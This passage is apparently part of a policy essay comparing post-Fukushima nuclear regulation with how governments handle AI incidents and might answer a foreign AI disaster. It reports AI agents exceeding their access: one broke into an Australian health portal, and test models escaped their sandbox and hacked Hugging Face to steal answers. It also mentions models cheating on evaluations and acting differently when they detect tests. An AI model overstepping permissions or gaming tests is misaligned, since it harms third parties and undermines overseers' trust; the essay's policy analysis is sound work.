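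These measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. They set conditions for training data, but no one needs permission to begin a training run. The security assessment also concentrates on what the model writes, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on topics such as banned political content and discrimination. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

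China could probably do more than its formal rules provide for. Its cabinet froze nuclear approvals within days of the Fukushima accident, and it could presumably also tell the country's few leading AI companies to stop a project without waiting for a new law.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has the expertise to test frontier models, but it relies on companies agreeing to share them. It is part of the science ministry and cannot license a model, order changes or block a release. In 2011, by contrast, the official who reviewed Britain's reactors also headed the body that licensed them.

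In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations for up to 30 days at a time. The emergency must threaten serious damage in the United Kingdom, so a disaster abroad would qualify only if ministers could point to a similar danger at home.

This table shows what each government could stop under the powers described above. It leaves out general powers, such as planning permission, which a government might use to delay a data centre.

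| | Models in use | New releases | Training under way | New training runs and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, one company at a time | Yes, but urgent orders need an apparent breach | No clear power | No clear power |
| United States | Possibly, through export licences | Possibly, through export licences; testing is voluntary | No clear power | Abroad, through limits on chips; no clear power at home |
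| China | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | No specific power, but political pressure would probably work | No specific power, but political pressure would probably work |
| Britain | Only in a domestic emergency | Only in a domestic emergency | Only in a domestic emergency | Only in a domestic emergency |

### What could an AI stress test measure?

A government that can't freeze AI could still review it, as the EU did with its reactors. Evaluators can already do part of such a review by giving a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, and scoring the results. The US government's testing centre has voluntary agreements with major developers to run such tests before release, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

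The EU could inspect models even more closely. Under its new regulation, the Commission can ask a developer for a model's weights, the same access the developer's employees have, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. The 2012 peer reviewers had much less access to Europe's reactors.

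An AI stress test could borrow the most useful idea from the nuclear stress test, which is to assume that protection has already failed. Evaluators could test a version of the model without its usual safeguards to find out how much it would help an attacker. They could then run a drill to measure how many hours the company took to notice a dangerous use, cut off access and confirm that no copy was still running, a figure similar to the time before nuclear fuel overheats in a blackout.

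Measuring how a model will behave in untested situations is much harder than calculating how fast a reactor core heats up, which engineers can do because they understand the physics. Scher and colleagues point out that training sets billions or trillions of weights automatically, and that no one can say with certainty how a model would act in circumstances unlike its training.

More testing helps only up to a point. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 trials and the model never misbehaves. They can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, because a model that misbehaved that often would have only a 5% chance of passing every trial (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). But if people use the model a million times a day, a rate just under 0.3% would mean almost 3,000 failures daily. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it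 can detect a test.

There is also no design basis for AI. A nuclear reviewer could compare Tihange's flood protection with a 10,000-year flood, but nobody has agreed on which events an AI model must withstand, or how rare an event must be before a developer may ignore it. The evaluators would produce scores, and someone would still have to decide which scores were acceptable. The results would go out of date quickly, because a developer can train the model further or connect it to new tools, and they would not cover models the government did not know about.

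The public would also have to trust the testers. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the American testing centre, now called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The NRC's task force published even the findings its own agency did not welcome, and a secret review by a centre under political direction would reassure far fewer people.

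### Is nuclear governance the wrong model?

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that the two technologies differ too much. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, that are hard to obtain and that inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many uses, so Afina and Lewis think it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as more developers publish their models. They also said in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that the comparison with nuclear war drew attention away from existing harms.

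Scher and colleagues argue, in effect, that frontier AI has a physical bottleneck too, because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

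A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. A group hiding a small cluster would therefore fall far behind, unless it found a much more efficient way to train.

That exception is a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of computing, so they also want to restrict some AI research. In the United States, such restrictions would run into the constitutional problem that Mark and Scher describe. Chip controls also do nothing about published models that people can already run on modest equipment. The reply therefore works fairly well for new frontier training but badly for models in use, while present law can do almost the reverse, reaching models in use more easily than new training.

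Afina and Lewis were writing mainly about the IAEA's inspections for weapons material. In the reviews after Fukushima, by contrast, European and American inspectors didn't have to look for hidden reactors, because every owner had needed a licence to build one. Legislators could require licences for AI too. Afina and Lewis suggest a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's, with risk assessments, audits and a staged launch for each product. Such a regulator would know what companies planned to release and could withhold approval after a disaster abroad, but it would need separate authority over training.

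## What have governments done after AI incidents so far?

Governments have mostly responded to trouble caused by foreign AI systems by either blocking the product until the company changed it or ordering a review. The blocks described below lasted between twelve days and ten weeks. Australia ordered a review after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. It now plans to create a regulator, but the measures it has announced don't suspend any product. None of these governments tried to halt the training of more capable models.

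### Blocks on single chatbots

Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. On 20 March that year, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of a small share of subscribers. At the end of the month, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited the leak, the lack of age checks, and the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data.

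OpenAI cut off Italian users, and in April the authority gave it a list of demands. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave people a way to object and asked users to confirm their age. The complaint about training data was the most far-reaching because it applied to the model itself, but OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain it.

South Korea's measure was milder. On 15 February 2025, the country's privacy regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended because the Chinese AI company had not complied with Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it, so the measure resembled an approval freeze more than a shutdown. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

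In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X, the social network that hosts Grok, promised stronger safeguards. Indonesia said it could block Grok again if X broke its promises.

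These blocks were short partly because the companies could meet the regulators' demands by changing a policy, a form or a filter. China's freeze on nuclear approvals, by contrast, could not end until the cabinet accepted a new safety plan. Blocking one chatbot also causes little disruption, since most users can switch to another the same day.

Some AI restrictions have had no such condition for lifting them. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 without setting an end date. The ban was a precaution against spying rather than a response to an incident, but it shows that looking only at suspensions that ended would overstate how consistently governments lift restrictions.

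### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an unreleased agent, a model that can carry out multi-step tasks on its own, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament by the government, to reconstruct what happened next.

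The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that there were other targets besides the portal.

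The harm was therefore small, but it took three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period in 2026 | Cause of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the break-in | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office had not heard | 9 days |

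OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

In March 2011 other governments knew about Fukushima within hours and could order reviews within days. Australia could not have ordered one for at least the first 83 days, because nobody had told it about the incident. A duty to report promptly would have let Australia know about a month sooner. It would not have helped before August, because OpenAI itself had apparently not yet noticed the break-in. To notice it earlier, the company would have needed to monitor its agents more closely during training. The Australian government was itself to blame for the last nine days of delay.

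### Australia's review and planned rules

On 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email, the Australian government commissioned a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, it would examine five matters:

- reporting requirements for AI incidents
- how government agencies share information and divide responsibility
- what AI companies must tell the government
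- whether existing laws and penalties deter such incidents
- how to protect government networks

Nobody was asked to test the OpenAI model, so in this respect the review resembled the American task force's study of the NRC's rules more than the EU's plant-by-plant stress tests. The department also worked with Services Australia and the government's cyber security agencies, so the government was partly reviewing itself.

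PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises both OpenAI and the government. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government was slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because it had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for a company's own agent doing something the company didn't intend. The review expects more such incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable ones outside Australia.

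Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, was more positive, saying the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". This seems generous, given that Services Australia learned of the break-in from the company whose agent carried it out.

On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that legislation would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have three duties:

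1. Allow independent evaluation of its models.
2. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
3. Notify the government rapidly of incidents.

The second duty matters most in a case like this one. The agent was an internal model, so a block on ChatGPT like Italy's would not have stopped it. Australia has no obvious way to supervise a training run in the United States, but it could make good security there a condition of doing business in Australia. If companies thought the Australian market worth the trouble, that would give Australia some influence over training, though far less than the power to stop it.

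The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but under several of them it only has to "consider" or "explore" a change. One of these concerns mandatory reporting, although Albanese has separately promised to introduce that.

The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The offence would address a gap, since hacking laws generally target people who mean to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to do so. Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Reporters asked Albanese whether it had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

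The Australian government wants its AI Safety Institute to assess the models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, said the plan did not explain where qualified people would come from or how anyone would check their ability. This is a reasonable worry, since the EU has a similar shortage of independent evaluators.

### How much did the break-in change?

Australia was already planning AI legislation before it knew about the break-in. Albanese (2026) set out plans for national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. Information Age reported at the time that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. In December the magazine still expected it in 2027.

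The break-in therefore doesn't seem to have made the law come sooner. It probably made the law stricter, particularly on incident reporting, and harder for companies to oppose. Fukushima had a similar effect in China, where it gave much more weight to advice the government had received two months earlier.

The Australian government also has reasons not to be too strict. It wants AI companies to invest in the country, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The review recommends encouraging such companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. But the companies could also gain leverage over the government, which may hesitate to fine investors it has courted.

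Albanese did not present a ban as an option. "You can't turn it off and pretend it isn't happening," he told reporters. Indian and British leaders took much the same position on nuclear power in 2011, although, unlike Albanese, they had domestic reactors they could have shut down.

OpenAI apologised in September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and set up an Australian taskforce on AI cyber risk. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Until parliament passes a law, Australia has to rely largely on these voluntary steps.

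### The American restriction on two Anthropic models

The US Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began in the same month as the Medicare break-in. They were a domestic measure, but they cut off users around the world.

It isn't clear what triggered the order. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). Anthropic also called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

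Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, its strongest model for cyber security, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune.

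Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that screens requests to a model, to block attempts to exploit software flaws. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that the company had worked with regulators to strengthen its safeguards.

The new classifier suggests the government was worried about hacking. But outsiders can't tell how serious the danger was, or whether the classifier removed it, without knowing the original concern.

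### How many cases fit review-and-resume?

| Case | Trigger | Measure | Length | Condition for lifting | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Data leak and privacy complaints | Order that led OpenAI to cut off Italian users | 4 weeks | Meet the regulator's demands | Clearer notices, a right to object, age confirmation |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Breaches of privacy law | No new downloads | 10 weeks | Comply with privacy law | Revised privacy policy |
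| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real people | Block | 3 weeks | Promise stronger safeguards | Safeguards and the threat of a new block |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real people | Block | 12 days | Promise stronger safeguards | Safeguards |
| Australia, OpenAI agent, 2026 | Break-in at a government portal | Rapid review, no suspension announced | Under 7 weeks from terms of reference to response | None needed | Planned regulator and legal duties |
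| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 (domestic) | Unspecified security concern | Export controls | 18 days | Satisfy the Commerce Department | New classifier |

All six cases broadly fit the review-and-resume pattern, because the technology stayed in use or came back after the company made or promised changes. Italy and South Korea fit best, because their regulators identified specific faults and made the company correct them. Indonesia and Malaysia seem to have relied more on X's promises than on any inspection of their own. Australia has completed a review, but most of the changes it plans are not yet law.

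Government responses to AI incidents had narrower lasting effects than those in nuclear power. After Fukushima, regulators in Europe, the United States and China required changes at every plant. Each of the five AI suspensions changed one company's products, and Italy's order did not require other chatbot companies to ask for their users' ages. Australia's planned law would be the exception, because it would apply to every frontier AI company operating there.

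These six cases are also poor evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster, because the known harm in each was small compared with one. None of it came close to the thresholds in the American kill-switch bill. The Grok images harmed the people in them, but a government could end most of that harm by making one company change one feature. None of the governments had to decide what to do about a danger that might be present in every company's models.

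The absence of a halt in six cases also does not show that halts are unlikely. Even if the six decisions had been independent, they would be compatible with a chance of a halt as high as about 39% per case, since at that rate six cases would all pass without a halt about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The decisions were not fully independent, because Malaysia acted one day after Indonesia and over the same images.

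Five of the six governments were dealing with companies that train their models in other countries, so they could not have ordered a halt to training. Only the United States had the developer on its own territory, and its order controlled who could use the two models but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

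## Would a foreign AI disaster bring a review or a halt?

If an AI disaster happened abroad, most governments would probably order a review and suspend only the products that most resembled the one that failed. A halt to training seems likely only in a country that was already close to one, as Germany was to a nuclear phase-out in 2011. People who write about AI policy disagree on this, and most either assume the disaster happens at home or don't say where.

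Such an event is often called a warning shot, meaning an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger plain to governments and the public. Some people use a narrower definition that requires the event itself to be a global catastrophe, and Fukushima would not meet it.

The size of the harm is a poor guide to the response. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve cases from the history of other technologies. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but it led to no significant change in policy on research with dangerous viruses. In the late 1990s, opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in many European countries after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though neither had much to do with the crops and Dolly harmed nobody. Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to remove the crops, and national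 bans led to a de facto moratorium in the EU.

Both events happened in Britain, so for most of Europe this was something like a halt after trouble abroad. It was an easy one, though, because shoppers could buy other food. AI Impacts also warns that it studied some of its cases less thoroughly than others.

### Would the public demand a shutdown?

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a major disaster would nearly stop AI research. The public could punish the company behind an AI disaster, whereas nobody can punish a virus, so the post rejects COVID-19 as the proof sceptics often cite that governments do little about even huge disasters. After Three Mile Island, Americans had an industry to blame, and regulation made new reactors too expensive to build, even though the accident did not conclusively kill anyone. The post predicts that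 if a large technology company caused millions of deaths, politicians would compete to condemn it and Congress would impose heavy burdens on anyone doing similar work. It expects a response as large as the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and perhaps as clumsy.

The point about blame is a good one, and COVID-19 does seem a poor comparison for a disaster with a known culprit. Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American nuclear industry was in trouble before the accident. Another problem, raised in several replies to the post, is that people may not agree that AI was the cause. In one reply's example, a nuclear warhead explodes in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, others blame terrorists or an accident, and by the time the evidence points to AI, the disaster is no longer news.

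The post is also about a domestic disaster caused by an American company. If a foreign company caused the disaster, people would direct much of their anger abroad. Politicians could blame that company, or the government that failed to supervise it, and say that their own country is different. American and French officials did much the same after Fukushima.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at a 2026 conference in Singapore that a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster would bring a "societal response" as well as a regulatory one. He predicted that people would say "shut it down" and that the trillions of dollars invested in AI would go to waste, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*.

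Russell has also repeated a private remark by the head of a leading AI company. According to NDTV, the executive thought the possible futures were so grim that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels writes that the executive doesn't expect governments to intervene effectively before such a disaster, and thinks a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe could follow if they never intervene.

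The executive expects regulation, which could easily mean a review after which work resumes, while Russell expects the public to demand a shutdown. Neither prediction specifies a country. Governments' responses to Chernobyl itself fit the executive's prediction better. Italy closed its plants after a referendum and the Soviet Union slowed construction, but most of the world's reactors kept running, though countries built fewer new ones for years.

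Russell was urging governments to act before a disaster, and the prospect of a furious public helps make that case. CNAS used the threat of a backlash similarly in 2025, when it warned that a single large AI disaster could stall American innovation. Both may still be right, but they have a reason to emphasise the backlash.

### Would governments explain it away?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but they don't expect a disaster to bring this about. They explain why in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

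They think a superintelligence that turned against people would not fail halfway and give them a chance to recover, so any disaster that people survive must come from a weaker system. Companies could then say the disaster has little to do with superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might reply that bad people are the real danger, and that the companies must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics.

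Confusion about the cause of an AI disaster could also make countries miss the chance to act. Suppose software running the machines in intensive care units started killing patients. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Fukushima was much easier to understand because people could see the explosions at the nuclear plant on television.

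Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

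This last argument could support either a review or a halt. Inspectors can more easily recommend a restart if they can explain what failed and why it won't fail again. If they can't, a cautious government has a reason to keep the suspension in place, but a government that wants to resume can argue that nobody has proved the technology was at fault.

Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that a fairly minor disaster could lead to a ban if people in government were ready for it. They cite the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government justified with the September 11 attacks, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. Germany in 2011 is probably a better example for AI policy, because the opposition already wanted to restore a phase-out law and the disaster that gave it the chance happened on the other side of the world.

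An incident in July 2026 was something like a small warning shot. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment without internet access. The models found unknown software flaws, moved through the company's network to a computer that was online, and inferred that the answers to their test were probably stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They then broke into its systems to get the answers. OpenAI apparently learned what its models had done about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack.

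A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a response to the statement, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that forcing companies to slow down would have seemed premature before the hack.

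But hardly anyone in this group asked for an immediate halt. CNAS wanted research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), mandatory incident reports, oversight of models that companies use internally, and more money for the government's testing centre, which has about $10 million a year compared with $88 million for its British counterpart. The employees asked for the option of slowing down later. The incident wasn't the only cause of their statement, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the pressure on governments back to Anthropic's disclosure in April of how well its Mythos model could find security flaws.

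What happened in July fits quite well with the complaint that people respond to warning signs with whatever policies they already had in mind. The broader complaint, that nobody responds to them, now looks too strong.

### When do disasters lead to treaties?

A halt in one country would achieve much less if companies kept training AI elsewhere, so it matters whether a disaster could lead to an international agreement. Past disasters suggest that an agreement is more likely when a respected institution with technical expertise already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main states' interests don't conflict too much, and somebody has a solution ready.

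Chernobyl met all five fairly well. Its fallout spread across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the radiation. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to the IAEA, which had staff who could draft a treaty. Within five months, its member states agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance. Fukushima received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, but led only to a non-binding Action Plan.

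| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima | An AI disaster abroad today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected technical institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | No close equivalent |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Depends on the case |
| Serious harm across borders | Yes | Little | Possible, since computer networks cross borders |
| Compatible interests | Enough for narrow treaties | Not enough for binding safety rules | Weak between the United States and China |
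| Ready solution | Yes, notification and assistance | Yes, but states disagreed about making it binding | Draft proposals |

The last column suggests that a binding agreement on AI would be slow to follow, and so does the response to COVID-19. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm was global, but states took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, the United States stayed out of it, and nobody can enforce it directly.

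This argument is unusual because it deals directly with harm in other countries. However, the conditions come from a handful of cases and overlap, so they can't give a reliable forecast. They also concern treaties, and a government can stop work at home without a treaty, as Germany did when it closed its reactors.

The Chernobyl conventions were also modest, because they left every country free to run its reactors as it liked. If an AI disaster produced a treaty quickly, it would probably be similar, with a duty to warn other governments about a dangerous incident but nothing to stop anyone from training a model. Such a duty would have been useful to Australia in 2026.

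### Could rules stop AI without a ban?

A government might also stop AI without deciding to. Regulators tend to add rules after each accident and seldom remove the old ones, a pattern that critics call a regulatory ratchet. Each rule may be reasonable, but together they can make a technology so expensive that companies give up on it. The usual example is the United States, which never banned new reactors, yet no company began building one for decades after Three Mile Island. Similarly, regulators in Western countries haven't forbidden vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, but they have made them very hard to run.

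If this is right, a series of reviews could add up to a halt, so the two are less distinct than they seem. Some features of AI would also help a ratchet work. Only a few companies train frontier models and only a few can make the chips, so a regulator has few firms to watch. Talented researchers tend to gather in a few places, and an industry forced out of its home country doesn't always rebuild in another.

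The nuclear evidence for the ratchet is mixed, because economic conditions also held back American reactors. Tightened rules can later be loosened, as the NRC's recent deregulation shows.

AI's pace is a bigger difficulty. Suppose new rules raise the cost of training a model of a given ability by 20% a year, while better methods halve it each year. After five years, the rules have multiplied the cost by about 2.5, but the better methods have divided it by 32, so training costs about 8% of what it did at the start. Rules that make a company wait for permission would slow it more than rules that cost money, since waiting time doesn't fall as methods improve.

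The ratchet argument is mainly about domestic rules. In that argument, a foreign disaster is one more occasion to add a rule, which is roughly what Fukushima was for the American regulator.

### Would leaders act to save themselves?

The nuclear comparison could mislead because an AI that could kill everyone would kill politicians too. No politician in Washington or Paris expected to die because of a reactor accident, so they could wait for one and then respond to the public. On this argument, leaders who understood the danger from AI would treat it like the threat of war with a rival power, and they might do so without any disaster at all. If a disaster did happen, they would care about what it revealed about the technology and hardly at all about where it happened.

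Nuclear weapons offer some support for the idea that governments can recognize a danger before a disaster, since governments understood how destructive the weapons would be before anyone had detonated one. But understanding a danger can achieve little. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the details and built thousands of weapons instead.

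Reactor accidents can't really test this argument, because nobody thought such an accident could kill everyone. The closest case is Germany's Ethics Commission, which based some of its reasoning on harm without clear limits but still gave the country a decade to stop using nuclear power. After an AI disaster that killed a few hundred people, leaders would have to infer from a weaker system's failure that AI could kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect companies to dispute that inference.

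### How does AI compare with nuclear power in 2011?

The arguments so far reach different conclusions partly because each relies on a different feature of the disaster or of the responding country. The record after Fukushima gives some idea of which features matter.

**Dependence and alternatives.** A country that depends heavily on AI could still halt training, because people would keep the models they already use. In the short run, a halt would be more like China's freeze on approving new reactors than Germany's reactor closures. Existing models would also serve as an alternative to better ones, much as wind and solar power were an alternative to nuclear power in Germany. Investors would be the first to lose, and their losses could be large. Leading American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to CNAS. In a country without a frontier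 developer, a halt would have little effect, good or bad.

Germany's organised opposition to nuclear power was about forty years old in 2011 and had a party in parliament. The pressure to slow AI is newer, and much of it comes from inside the industry and from a few legislators. In September 2026, the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on AI safety called on all frontier companies to restrain themselves by agreeing on a common pace, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

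Probably the largest difference from Germany, which had a nuclear exit plan in law, is that none of the four governments compared earlier has a law written to stop AI training. A leader who wanted a halt would have to draft one while the disaster was still in the news. The law would have to define which training to stop, which is harder than listing 17 reactors. Tools like those the AI employees asked for would make this easier, even if nobody intended to use them soon.

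**A cause that someone can find and fix**

Engineers understood within weeks that Fukushima had lost power and cooling, so other countries could buy pumps and generators. In an AI disaster, investigators might quickly find the immediate cause, such as a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, but the underlying cause could be much harder to find and fix. CNAS describes alignment as a scientific problem that still needs new discoveries. It also reports that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on the hardest tasks set by the evaluator METR.

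Chinese officials could end their freeze on nuclear approvals because they knew how to write the safety plan it required. If a government suspended training until developers could prove that a model would not misbehave, and nobody knew how to prove it, the suspension would become a halt. A government that wanted to avoid this could set an easier condition. Regulators mostly did this after Fukushima by asking for backup equipment without settling how large a flood could be.

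Rivalry between states played only a small part in the nuclear decisions of 2011, since France gained no power over Germany when Germany closed its reactors. With AI, a state that halts alone may fall behind. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing even though both would be safer if both stopped.

As an illustration, two states each score 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. If only one continues, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state then does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If a disaster convinces both that racing ahead alone is dangerous even for the winner, the 4 might fall to 2. Each state would then do better by pausing if it were confident that the other had paused, but it would still do better by continuing if the other continued. A disaster could therefore make an agreement possible without bringing one about,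 and much would depend on whether each side could check on the other.

American and Chinese officials have at least begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue, with a further round in November, and to a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). In October they were discussing whether their leaders' next meeting could produce cooperation on AI, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). A Townhall column (2026) argues that the two governments can cooperate even without trust, because an AI threat from a company in either country endangers both.

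Chinese suspicion of the United States is still strong. Chinese experts quoted in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, see the American debate about slowing AI as another way to hold China back. The Center for American Progress thinks important groups may not consider a slower pace until the US or Chinese government takes the idea seriously.

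Rivalry would also affect how people explain a disaster. A CNAS article (2023) suggests that China's haste to develop AI could cause a disaster there, as haste has caused others in China before. American officials could then easily blame the Chinese system, as French officials blamed the Soviet one after Chernobyl, and conclude that American companies should keep going. They would find it harder to dismiss a disaster in a friendly country with similar companies.

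Rivalry is only one of these factors. It matters most for the United States and China, and much less for a country with one middling developer, because that country is not going to win the race anyway.

### The same disaster in two versions of one country

In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, warned that a Chernobyl-style AI catastrophe was only a matter of time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). Suppose one happens in country A. An AI agent made by a company there gets into the electricity grid's control systems and cuts the power for five days. Several hundred people die. Country B keeps its electricity, but its hospitals, banks and power companies use agents from the same company, and it has a frontier developer of its own.

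In the first case, B resembles France in 2011. AI runs through much of its economy, the government and the large parties support the national developer, and no law provides for a halt. Within a month, investigators in A find that the agent exploited a flaw in widely used control software and had more access than it needed.

B would probably act within a week. It would suspend the foreign company's agents wherever they can control essential services, but leave ordinary chatbots alone and let AI training continue throughout. AI suspensions so far have lasted ten weeks at most, but a deadly blackout is much more serious than the incidents that prompted them, so two to three months seems a reasonable estimate for this suspension. Developers would test their own models and a regulator would check the results. This could take a year or more, but the agents would return long before it was finished.

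Now imagine B resembles Germany. Several years ago its parliament passed a law to end training runs above a certain size, and last autumn a new government postponed it against the wishes of most voters. A large movement wants the law back, an important election is two weeks away, and businesses are fairly happy with the models they have. Investigators in A know how the agent got in, but not why it attacked the grid.

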